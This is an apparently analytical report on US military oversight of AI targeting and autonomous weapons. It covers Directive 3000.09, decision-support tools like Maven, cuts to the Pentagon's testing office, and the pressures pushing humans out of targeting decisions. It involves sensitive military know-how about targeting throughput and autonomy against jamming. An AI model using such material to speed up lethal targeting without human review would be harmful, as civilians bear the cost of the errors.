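Decision-support systems create the largest gap in oversight. If a program ranks targets and an officer orders the strikes, the program can influence the use of force without counting as a weapon, so the rules for weapons may not apply to it.

In its April 2026 review of AI purchases, GAO found that companies had sometimes introduced AI to agencies that had no specific requirement for it. Without a requirement, testers have no agreed standard to test against.

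### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive requires realistic testing, trained operators and clear controls for both autonomous weapon systems and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. While the Pentagon was preparing the current version, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the directive had never required a "human in the loop".

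Most autonomous weapons also need two senior reviews. The Pentagon's policy chief, its research and engineering chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. The policy chief, the vice chairman and the Pentagon's acquisition chief must then approve it before fielding. They check, for example, that the weapon will stop or ask for instructions if it can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended.

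The directive does cover gradual change. An autonomous weapon needs senior review even if it is a modified version of an older, non-autonomous weapon. A weapon that has already passed needs another review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures become substantially different. Officials are supposed to compare it with the version they last approved, not with the previous software version, so small changes should add up. But the directive doesn't define "substantially", and the rule works only if someone keeps track of the accumulated changes. A working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only if a service or agency asks.

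Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- weapons that defend occupied bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target equipment;
- similar weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

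A weapon counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects the target, even if software finds, identifies and ranks targets, chooses when to fire and steers the weapon in its final approach. Cheap drones with terminal guidance therefore usually need no senior review. The automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis probably fall under the exemption for defensive weapons, even though Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Exempt weapons must still go through testing and legal review.

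The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines or anything that isn't a weapon system. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that it also doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, but not the separate rules on testing and legal review. The directive sets no end date for these waivers, and Human Rights Watch urged the Pentagon to limit them. Because the directive is department policy and not law, the Barrier Removal Board might be able to set aside more of it.

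### One tool, four upgrades

In a hypothetical artillery headquarters, analysts watch drone video on a map displayed by a program. An officer who decides to attack something types its coordinates into a separate fire-control computer. The army then upgrades the program four times. The table classifies each upgrade under the 2023 directive, though Pentagon lawyers might classify the second and third differently.

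| Upgrade | New function | Status under the directive | Likely reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection | Marks possible vehicles in the video | Outside it, because the program isn't a weapon system | Ordinary software testing and security approval |
| 2. Ranking | Ranks the vehicles as targets and suggests a weapon for each | Probably still outside it | The same |
| 3. Direct link | Sends coordinates to a launcher when an officer approves a target | Probably part of a semi-autonomous weapon system | Weapon testing and legal review, but no senior review |
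| 4. Approval by type | Attacks any missile launcher it finds in a chosen area for one hour | Autonomous weapon system | Two senior reviews, plus testing and legal review |

The fourth upgrade clearly crosses the line, because the officer now approves a type of target and the software picks the individual targets. Under the directive, an operator can select a particular formation of tanks as a group, but "any tank" is too general.

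Oversight is weakest at the second upgrade, when officers go from choosing among whatever analysts noticed to mostly seeing what the software puts at the top of a list. If the software gives too much weight to trucks parked near a known base, it could lead officers to attack civilian drivers. Weapons testers might never examine the software because it doesn't fire anything.

The third upgrade makes the rules for weapons apply, but reviewers may concentrate on the new link. By then the detector and the ranking have been in daily use for perhaps two years, and the people who chose their settings may have left. Those settings may no longer be suitable, because a detector that flags anything suspicious is useful when analysts check every result but more dangerous when one click can launch a strike.

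The link also speeds up the work, which leaves officers less time to consider each target. The weapon would remain semi-autonomous because an operator would still select every target, and its status doesn't depend on how carefully they do it.

Suppose the supplier replaces the detection model after the fourth upgrade. The weapon needs another senior review only if officials decide that the new algorithm takes it outside what they approved. But the directive requires tests to confirm that the change hasn't weakened critical safety features, and the Pentagon's operational testing office can order a retest of the whole system. The rules cover this case fairly well if there are enough testers to apply them.

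### Legal review of modified weapons

Directive 3000.09 requires lawyers to review the planned purchase or modification of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon for compliance with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. If the weapon needs senior approval, they complete a preliminary review before development and a full one before fielding. Because modifications require legal review, a modified weapon shouldn't automatically keep the earlier version's legal approval.

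However, the directive doesn't define "modification". Adding an autonomous mode surely counts, but it is less obvious whether retraining a model on new pictures or connecting the weapon to another database does. Lawyers also depend on testers. To judge whether a weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians well enough to be lawful, they need test results for the version that forces will use.

Treaty law may cover more than the directive does. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires parties to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". A program that ranks targets fits "means or method" more easily than "weapon system". The United States isn't a party to the protocol and conducts legal reviews under its own policy.

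### A comparison with Ukraine

Ukraine is a party to the protocol, but its wartime approval process is much lighter than the American one because one directorate of the General Staff both tests and approves drones. In the United States, the military services test their own weapons, but a separate office that reports to the defense secretary oversees testing for programs on its list.

Ukraine's arrangement is faster, but officials under pressure to approve a weapon have less reason to look hard for its faults. This is partly offset because the approvals are valid only during the war and soldiers at the front quickly report what doesn't work. American units at peace get much less of that feedback, so they depend more on formal testing.

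### The update due in September 2026

According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the president's June 5 order to deploy AI models faster, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), also gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, which sets the rules for autonomous weapons, and required a review every year after that. The update was due by September 3 and was still pending on July 24, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* appeared. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since, and a new version could change any of the directive's 2023 rules.

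CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Just Security's article argues for the smaller change of tightening the existing definitions, because people confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

CSIS's proposal would do more to close the gap in oversight of decision support, but it needs a limit, because maps and weather forecasts also influence strikes. It could reasonably cover only software that names, ranks or rules out particular targets. The second upgrade in the example would then need review as part of a weapon.

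### Cuts to the testing office

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30 and gave it seven days to end its contractor support, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Many of the 126 positions were already empty. Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* reports that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff before the order. It had grown back to 45 positions by September 2025, but the reorganization eliminated the directorate that handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies.

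GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 30, 2026) found that the changes had simplified some processes but had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Staff told GAO they had taken on more programs, some in fields they didn't know well. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. A halt to one support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

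The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of the programs removed had finished testing, some had been canceled or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. The list came to about 3.2 programs per civilian employee before the staff cuts and 3.8 after. The workload per person therefore rose less than the job losses suggest, partly because the office was overseeing fewer programs. These rough figures don't account for the loss of contractors and expertise.

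Oversight is thinnest for programs on the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast track that skips some usual purchasing steps. In February 2026 the office's list included only 15 of about 110 such programs. Staff worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid tests that the law requires. The problem probably predates Hegseth's order, since the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programs. Not all of the 110 are AI programs, and the services' own teams may test those that the office doesn't oversee. GAO identified a higher risk, but no case of a weapon reaching troops with a fault that the office had missed.

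The office has removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The reports had let outsiders follow a weapon's test results from year to year, which is especially useful when the weapon keeps changing. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, demanded an explanation in August.

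### The responsible-AI office

The Pentagon calls its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI." GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, examined how well that approach was working. In February 2026, the division in charge still had only three of its ten posts filled, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the others while the Pentagon was restructuring the AI office, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete.

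The council that coordinates this work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a set of generative AI tools. Four parts of the Pentagon told GAO they had run into problems during those months that collaboration could have helped with. The council has since resumed meeting but still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet. Because the meetings stopped before Hegseth took office in January 2025, his push for speed can't be the only cause.

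Between June and August 2025, GAO also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one use of AI each. Seven respondents said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and the other three didn't know whether anyone would, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Four respondents said none of the requirements for their system matched the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The Marine Corps said responsible-AI tools weren't available on classified networks, and the Air Force said suppliers revealed too little about their models.

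The survey's ten cases can't represent the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had counted by February 2026, a total that officials thought was probably too low. The survey also came before Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, so it can't show what that strategy changed. But if a program office doesn't know whether anyone will monitor a system, it may not notice when an update makes the system worse.

GAO reported in April 2026 that the Pentagon wasn't collecting lessons from buying AI. The White House budget office had told agencies a year earlier to share such knowledge through an online repository, but the Pentagon wasn't prepared to do so. One office could therefore buy an upgrade without learning that it had caused trouble elsewhere. The Pentagon also hasn't finished defining which of its jobs count as AI work, although GAO had recommended it, so it can't easily tell how many specialists it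 lacks.

### The case for fewer checks

Hegseth justified the testing cuts with an internal review that he said had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that delayed useful equipment. The services have their own test teams, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. In a November 2025 speech he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," meaning that he would accept more failed purchases if troops were less likely to go into battle without what they need.

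Drones make this argument more persuasive, because troops without a defense against them can die while officials finish paperwork. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said the task force wouldn't accept a "slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

Delaying a new defense to test it is justified when the test would save more lives than the delay would lose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a defense would save two lives a month but has a 10 percent chance of containing a fault that would kill 50 people. A test that always finds the fault would save five lives on average. A one-month delay would lose two lives and a six-month delay would lose 12, so the test is worth doing only if it takes less than two and a half months. Officials rarely know such numbers in advance, but the example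 suggests that making tests faster can be better than skipping them or leaving them slow.

The claim of redundancy has some support, since GAO agreed that the reorganization had simplified some processes. But Warren and Norcross complain in a letter that the Pentagon has provided no analysis to justify the cuts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The testing office was still studying its workforce and workload in June 2026, more than a year after it started losing staff.

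Some checks also speed up adoption by giving people a reason to trust the technology. According to GAO, the Pentagon's 2022 plan treats responsible AI as a way to overcome hesitancy. The West Point experiment offers some support for this idea, because cadets relied more on an adviser that researchers described as well tested. Skipping a trial can speed up a purchase but still delay adoption if commanders then leave the software switched off.

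This reply doesn't justify every check. A commander learns how a tool behaves from a realistic trial, but a second security review of the same software for a different service usually adds much less. The Pentagon could drop many repeated approvals without losing the information that builds trust, but independent testers would be much harder to do without.

### Possible remedies

Continuous testing would help with models that change after approval. Testers would run each new version on the same set of cases, compare it with the version they originally approved, and occasionally repeat a full trial with operators. With 400 test images, they could measure an accuracy of 90 percent to within about three percentage points. That is enough to notice a fall to 85 percent, but spotting a fall of one point would take several thousand images. Developers would have to keep the test images out of training,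 and testers would have to add new ones as enemies change their equipment and camouflage.

In a separate report on testing policy, GAO recommended involving testers earlier, testing in repeated cycles and getting regular feedback from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

Reviews could also depend on what an upgrade lets the software do. Reviewers would reassess a program when it started to rank targets, gained a connection to a weapon, removed a human step or moved to a new environment. In the artillery example, the second, third and fourth upgrades would trigger a review, while a patch that made the map load faster would not. The directive already treats changes to approved autonomous weapons in a similar way, so the main reform would be to extend this approach to decision-support software.

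If suppliers replaced the model behind each of the Pentagon's 378 known uses of AI every four months, there would be 1,134 changes a year, too many for a small central office to examine. The military services would have to handle routine changes themselves and refer those that affect the use of force to the central office. They would also need to keep a running record of changes since the last full review.

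Incident reporting would show reviewers where to look. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would create a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Near misses are useful because they usually happen more often than disasters. Patriot crews reported near misses with friendly aircraft in the 1991 war, 12 years before the fatal shootdowns. But units may hide mistakes if they expect punishment, and suppliers may resist reports that could lose them contracts. Someone also has to read the reports and be able to order changes.

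The draft bill would also write the senior review into law, which should make it harder for officials to set aside. Systems would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, so investigators could trace an error more easily. The testing office would have to make sure these systems work against enemies who adapt. Yet the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

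These remedies depend on having enough qualified staff. If Congress requires more reviews without adding staff to do them, programs will wait longer and commanders will have better reasons to ask for waivers. GAO suggested that lawmakers consider whether to explicitly require oversight of fast-track programs, and whether the Pentagon needs its own store of test data instead of relying on a contractor's.

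Money is probably a smaller obstacle to rebuilding the Pentagon's testing office than lost expertise. The $300 million a year that the Pentagon expected to save by shrinking the office is about half of one percent of the $58.5 billion requested for AI-related investments in fiscal 2027. Expertise will take longer to restore, because judging an electronic warfare system or a targeting model requires years of experience, and many of the people who had it have left.

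## Does gradual adoption create pressure for more automation?

When a military speeds up one step of a process, work piles up at the next. If people do that next step, their commanders have a reason to automate it too. If this happens at enough steps, it could remove people from the process without anyone having decided to automate the whole of it.

### How the bottleneck moves

A process can't run faster than its slowest step. Suppose a headquarters can find 100 targets a day, review 200 and strike 150. It will strike 100 a day. If software lets it find 1,000, it will strike 150, because it lacks the aircraft and ammunition to strike more. Review will limit it only once it has enough of both to strike more than 200.

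The next bottleneck can be logistics rather than a human decision. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that the US Army's faster targeting will make artillery units run out of ammunition quickly unless resupply also speeds up. That creates pressure to automate delivery planning, which raises fewer concerns than automating decisions to fire.

Gradual adoption makes such mismatches likely because it speeds up different steps at different times. A military that redesigned the whole process at once could match the steps' speeds, but it could also automate the review from the start.

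The best-known figures are for Maven, which reportedly went from processing fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000 with image recognition and 5,000 with Claude. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces the claim of a fivefold gain with Claude to one anonymous official at the agency that analyzes satellite imagery, who spoke to the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson for a book about Maven. It isn't clear whether "processing" a target includes checking it thoroughly.

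The war with Iran offers a partial check on these numbers. American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. They hit 1,000 on the first day and roughly 6,000 in the first ten, by Manson's count in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, so the pace fell to about 250 a day over the last four weeks. At 5,000 a day, staff could have processed 190,000 targets over the 38 days, so something other than processing capacity, such as a shortage of worthwhile targets or of weapons, probably limited the strikes.

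The size of the increase also depends on the comparison. CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry say the pace was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Neither comparison shows how long people spent on each target, and staff could have reviewed many fixed sites months before the war.

### Less time for each target

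Suppose 20 people review targets and each works 10 hours a day. Together they have 12,000 minutes.

| Targets a day | Time for each target | Reviewers needed to keep 120 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 minutes | 20 |
| 1,000 | 12 minutes | 200 |
| 5,000 | 2.4 minutes | 1,000 |

Less review time per target doesn't always mean weaker checks. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. By that estimate, a 120-minute review contained 3.6 minutes of analysis. If software did all the gathering, reviewers could spend 12 minutes analyzing each of 1,000 targets, which is more than before. At 5,000 targets, they would have less than before. Cukor's percentages are rough, and he has an interest in Maven's reputation.

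A headquarters with too many targets for its reviewers has four basic choices:

- **More staff.** Keeping the original two hours at 5,000 targets a day would take 980 more reviewers, and they would need training and security clearances.
- **Fewer targets.** The team could review the 100 most important ones and ignore the rest.
- **Thinner review.** The team could approve each target after a quick look, which makes automation bias more dangerous.
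- **Automated review.** If software cleared 90 percent of the 5,000 targets, people would have 24 minutes for each of the other 500. But if 1 percent of the targets it cleared were wrong, 45 mistakes a day would get past without anyone looking.

Pursuing fewer targets makes sense when ammunition is short or the extra targets matter little. Adding staff makes sense when mistakes would be very serious and the military has time to train people. Reviewing each target less thoroughly is the easiest option to slip into because it needs no budget or formal decision, especially if superiors count strikes and rarely learn about errors. Automating the review becomes attractive when targets move quickly, but it depends on software that can catch mistakes the first program missed. A headquarters could also combine these options, for example by giving buildings in a city a full review and tanks in open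 country a short one.

The Army's goals point toward the last two choices. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that Army leaders hope to make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people split that work evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Jamming

Jamming gives militaries a more direct reason to automate, because a pilot who loses the radio link to a drone can't steer it. Terminal guidance lets the drone finish the attack by itself once the pilot has locked on to a target. Russia's portable jammers protect valuable equipment out to about 200 to 300 meters. Ukrainian software can recognize targets in combat from an average of one kilometer away, so it can take over before the drone reaches the jamming.

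In March 2025, CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reached their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need one or two drones to reach a target instead of about seven, which would give units that are short of drones a strong reason to adopt autonomous navigation.

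The estimate comes from interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology, not from a controlled trial. Reaching a target also means only coming within a "reasonable radius" of it, which may not be close enough to destroy a tank. The gain depends on the pilot's skill. Frontline operators told CSIS that highly skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time, so guidance would roughly double their success rate, while a poor pilot's might improve fivefold or more.

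Jamming also can't account for the whole improvement, because guidance software helps with two other problems. Hills block radio signals, and the video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late. A truck moving at 80 kilometers an hour travels 44 to 67 meters in that time.

Russia and Ukraine are both adopting AI-enhanced drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that Russian developers announced in May 2025 that they had begun mass-producing the Tyuvik, a drone that resists jamming and strikes by itself after an operator picks the target. Ukraine began buying AI-enhanced drones in 2024, but only 10,000 of them, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

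Militaries can also counter jamming without automation by using fiber-optic drones, which nobody Manson interviewed for her book had foreseen. She doubts that the cables would work for drones launched from ships in a war over Taiwan, so navies probably face more pressure from jamming to adopt autonomy than armies do.

### Too few people

Ukraine has far fewer soldiers to draw on than Russia, and its armed forces want to replace people in direct combat with machines. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, they attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and drones but no infantry. People operated all of the machines remotely, so the attack kept soldiers out of danger without leaving any decisions to the machines.

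Some automation does replace workers. CSIS says that AI does 99 percent of the work people used to do in extracting intelligence from sound and text. Probasco reports that in US Army exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and about 20 people to match the performance of a celebrated Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from 2003. But this compares exercises with a real war, and the 20 people don't include the engineers from at least 21 companies who helped build the system.

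The United States has less need to save labor than Ukraine. The Congressional Research Service found no Pentagon statement that AI is meant to shrink the armed forces. It also expects AI to create work, because people have to monitor the algorithms, manage the data and defend the networks. A headquarters that cuts its targeting staff might therefore have to rehire some of them to monitor the software.

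### Fear of a faster opponent

Speed matters most when a force has little time to hit a target. If a missile launcher moves every 10 minutes, a force that takes 12 minutes to find and strike it will nearly always miss. Air defense crews may have even less time. The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 had about a minute. Each side then has a reason to remove any human step that its opponent has removed.

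American officials say they see this pressure in China. A defense intelligence official quoted by SpaceNews said that Beijing regards AI as a race to weaponize the technology first. Manson, who is more skeptical, told Bateman that American officials partly invented the fear of Chinese AI to justify their own program. She pointed out that US documents raised the subject before Chinese military documents did. Even an exaggerated fear can drive a race, because it can lead one side to build real weapons that its rival then responds to.

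So far this fear has mostly sped up buying and deployment. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the president's June 2026 memorandum put speed ahead of the Pentagon's ability to evaluate what it deploys. That could leave people supervising software they don't understand, but they would still decide whether to strike.

Officials may also overestimate what speed can achieve. In Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson points out that the United States had not achieved its stated aims in Iran despite hitting a huge number of targets. She cites former defense secretary Jim Mattis, who said that targeting is no substitute for strategy.

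### Rulers who distrust their officers

A ruler who fears a coup, or doubts that soldiers will obey, might prefer machines to people. Horowitz makes a version of this argument about autocracies that distrust their own people. It is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than for the other pressures.

The closest example is China's possible use of decision-support systems to make up for its officers' weak judgment. But that would reflect doubts about the officers' competence, not their loyalty, and the software would advise officers rather than replace them.

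Distrust can also discourage automation. A suspicious ruler may insist on approving important decisions personally, or worry that whoever controls the software could turn it against the government. Or the ruler may watch officers more closely instead of automating their work. Manson notes that headquarters can now watch operators move around the battlefield and put a tracking beacon on a person. Russia's early drone doctrine kept reconnaissance aircraft under high command, which concentrated human control without reducing it.

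### What holds automation back

American commanders are accountable under the law of war and their rules of engagement for the force they use. Steckler writes that no rules of engagement yet exist for autonomous systems. For example, human crews can fire back in self-defense without the usual approvals, but it is unclear whether a machine's fire could ever count as self-defense. Law isn't the only restraint on automation. Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, yet its forces still leave decisions to attack to people.

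Commanders also have an interest in keeping their authority, since approving strikes is part of a senior officer's status. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads American forces in the Middle East, has promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Directive 3000.09 does not require this. An officer can keep the right to decide but have too little time to review each strike, so this restraint on automation protects formal authority better than it protects careful review.

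Unreliability is probably the strongest restraint on autonomous weapons today. The Pentagon tried to adapt Maven's algorithms so that drones could recognize Chinese warships. The algorithms sometimes worked in demonstrations, but they could lose a ship when sea spray hit the camera lens. In another American test, a drone boat accidentally switched into autonomous mode, overturned the boat towing it and headed for the captain in the water, according to Bateman and Manson. In January 2026, the head of a Ukrainian company that makes guidance modules called the state of drone swarming "overstated".

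How much error a military accepts depends on where it is fighting. Officials told Manson that they would take more risks at sea than in a city, where a miss is more likely to hit civilians. Autonomous weapons may therefore appear first in places that commanders have declared free of civilian traffic.

Doctrine slows automation because it determines who must approve what. Probasco writes that Maven lets staff send a strike request up the existing chain of command, so the Army could adopt it without rewriting its approval rules. Removing one of those approvals would mean changing procedures, training and responsibilities. An organization that is slow to change may therefore be slow both to adopt AI and to take people out of decisions.

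Ukraine trained over 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 even though better autonomy was available. Steckler argues that this is because people still outperform the machines and mistakes by fully autonomous weapons would matter more. Ukraine was also building far more drones, so it needed some of the new pilots just to fly them. Software that makes each pilot more effective can increase the demand for pilots, at least until one person can control many aircraft.

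### Faster work and narrower control

Pressure to automate is a reason to take people out of a process, but it doesn't show that human control has actually narrowed. Most of the impressive numbers don't show that either. Maven's daily targets, the 20-person targeting cell and the strikes on Iran all show faster work, which could be consistent with careful human decisions, rushed ones or almost none.

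The best evidence that the human role is narrowing comes from Manson's reporting in 2023 and 2024. People on the Maven program told her that humans took part at six points in their decision cycle. She told Hendrix that software was replacing people at three of those points and reducing a person to a supervisor at a fourth. People still made the final decision to strike. The count treats all six points alike, although copying coordinates between screens matters much less than checking whether a building is a school. It also dates from before Claude and similar models became an important part of the system.

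Terminal guidance reduces the pilot's control in a different way. The pilot still chooses the target and can adjust the drone's course slightly if the link holds. But if jamming cuts the link, the pilot can't call off the attack, even if a civilian car pulls up. At 100 kilometers an hour, a drone that locks on from a kilometer away flies for 36 seconds after the pilot's last guaranteed chance to intervene.

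Neither case shows that automation made attacks more or less accurate. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven's AI reduced harm or improved accuracy. A rise in deaths doesn't prove that AI made targeting worse either, since more strikes can kill more people even if each is as accurate as before. Manson wants the military to disclose how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to check each target. Those figures would reveal a loss of human control much better than the number of strikes.

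### Can automation replace skill?

Automation should appeal most to forces that struggle to train people. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, while Ukrainian soldiers told Steckler that an ordinary FPV pilot takes about three months to become minimally effective. The first figure may cover only learning to switch on the guidance, while the second may also include learning to find a target and survive near the front. Still, weaker pilots gain the most from guidance, so it does replace some skill at the controls.

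The force then needs other skills. Technicians have to fit the guidance equipment to each model of drone, which took one Ukrainian supplier several weeks to a month. Engineers have to retrain the software when the enemy changes its camouflage. Soldiers and developers also spent years improving Maven together, in cycles of about 90 days, before it let a small team do the work of a large one. A military with little organizational capital can buy the resulting system, but it will find it harder to keep it working when conditions change.

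In adoption-capacity theory's terms, automating a task reduces the organizational capacity needed for that task but increases the capacity needed for maintenance, testing and supervision. A weak organization is likely to notice the reduction first, and even the US Army cut Patriot crews' training after the 1991 Gulf War.

Ukraine's experience can't show whether weak organizations automate more, because Ukraine is short of people but unusually good at experimenting. A better test would compare forces with similar equipment that face similar jamming but differ in how well they train. If the poorly trained forces gave their machines more authority, and kept doing so after mistakes, they would be using automation to make up for skill they lacked.
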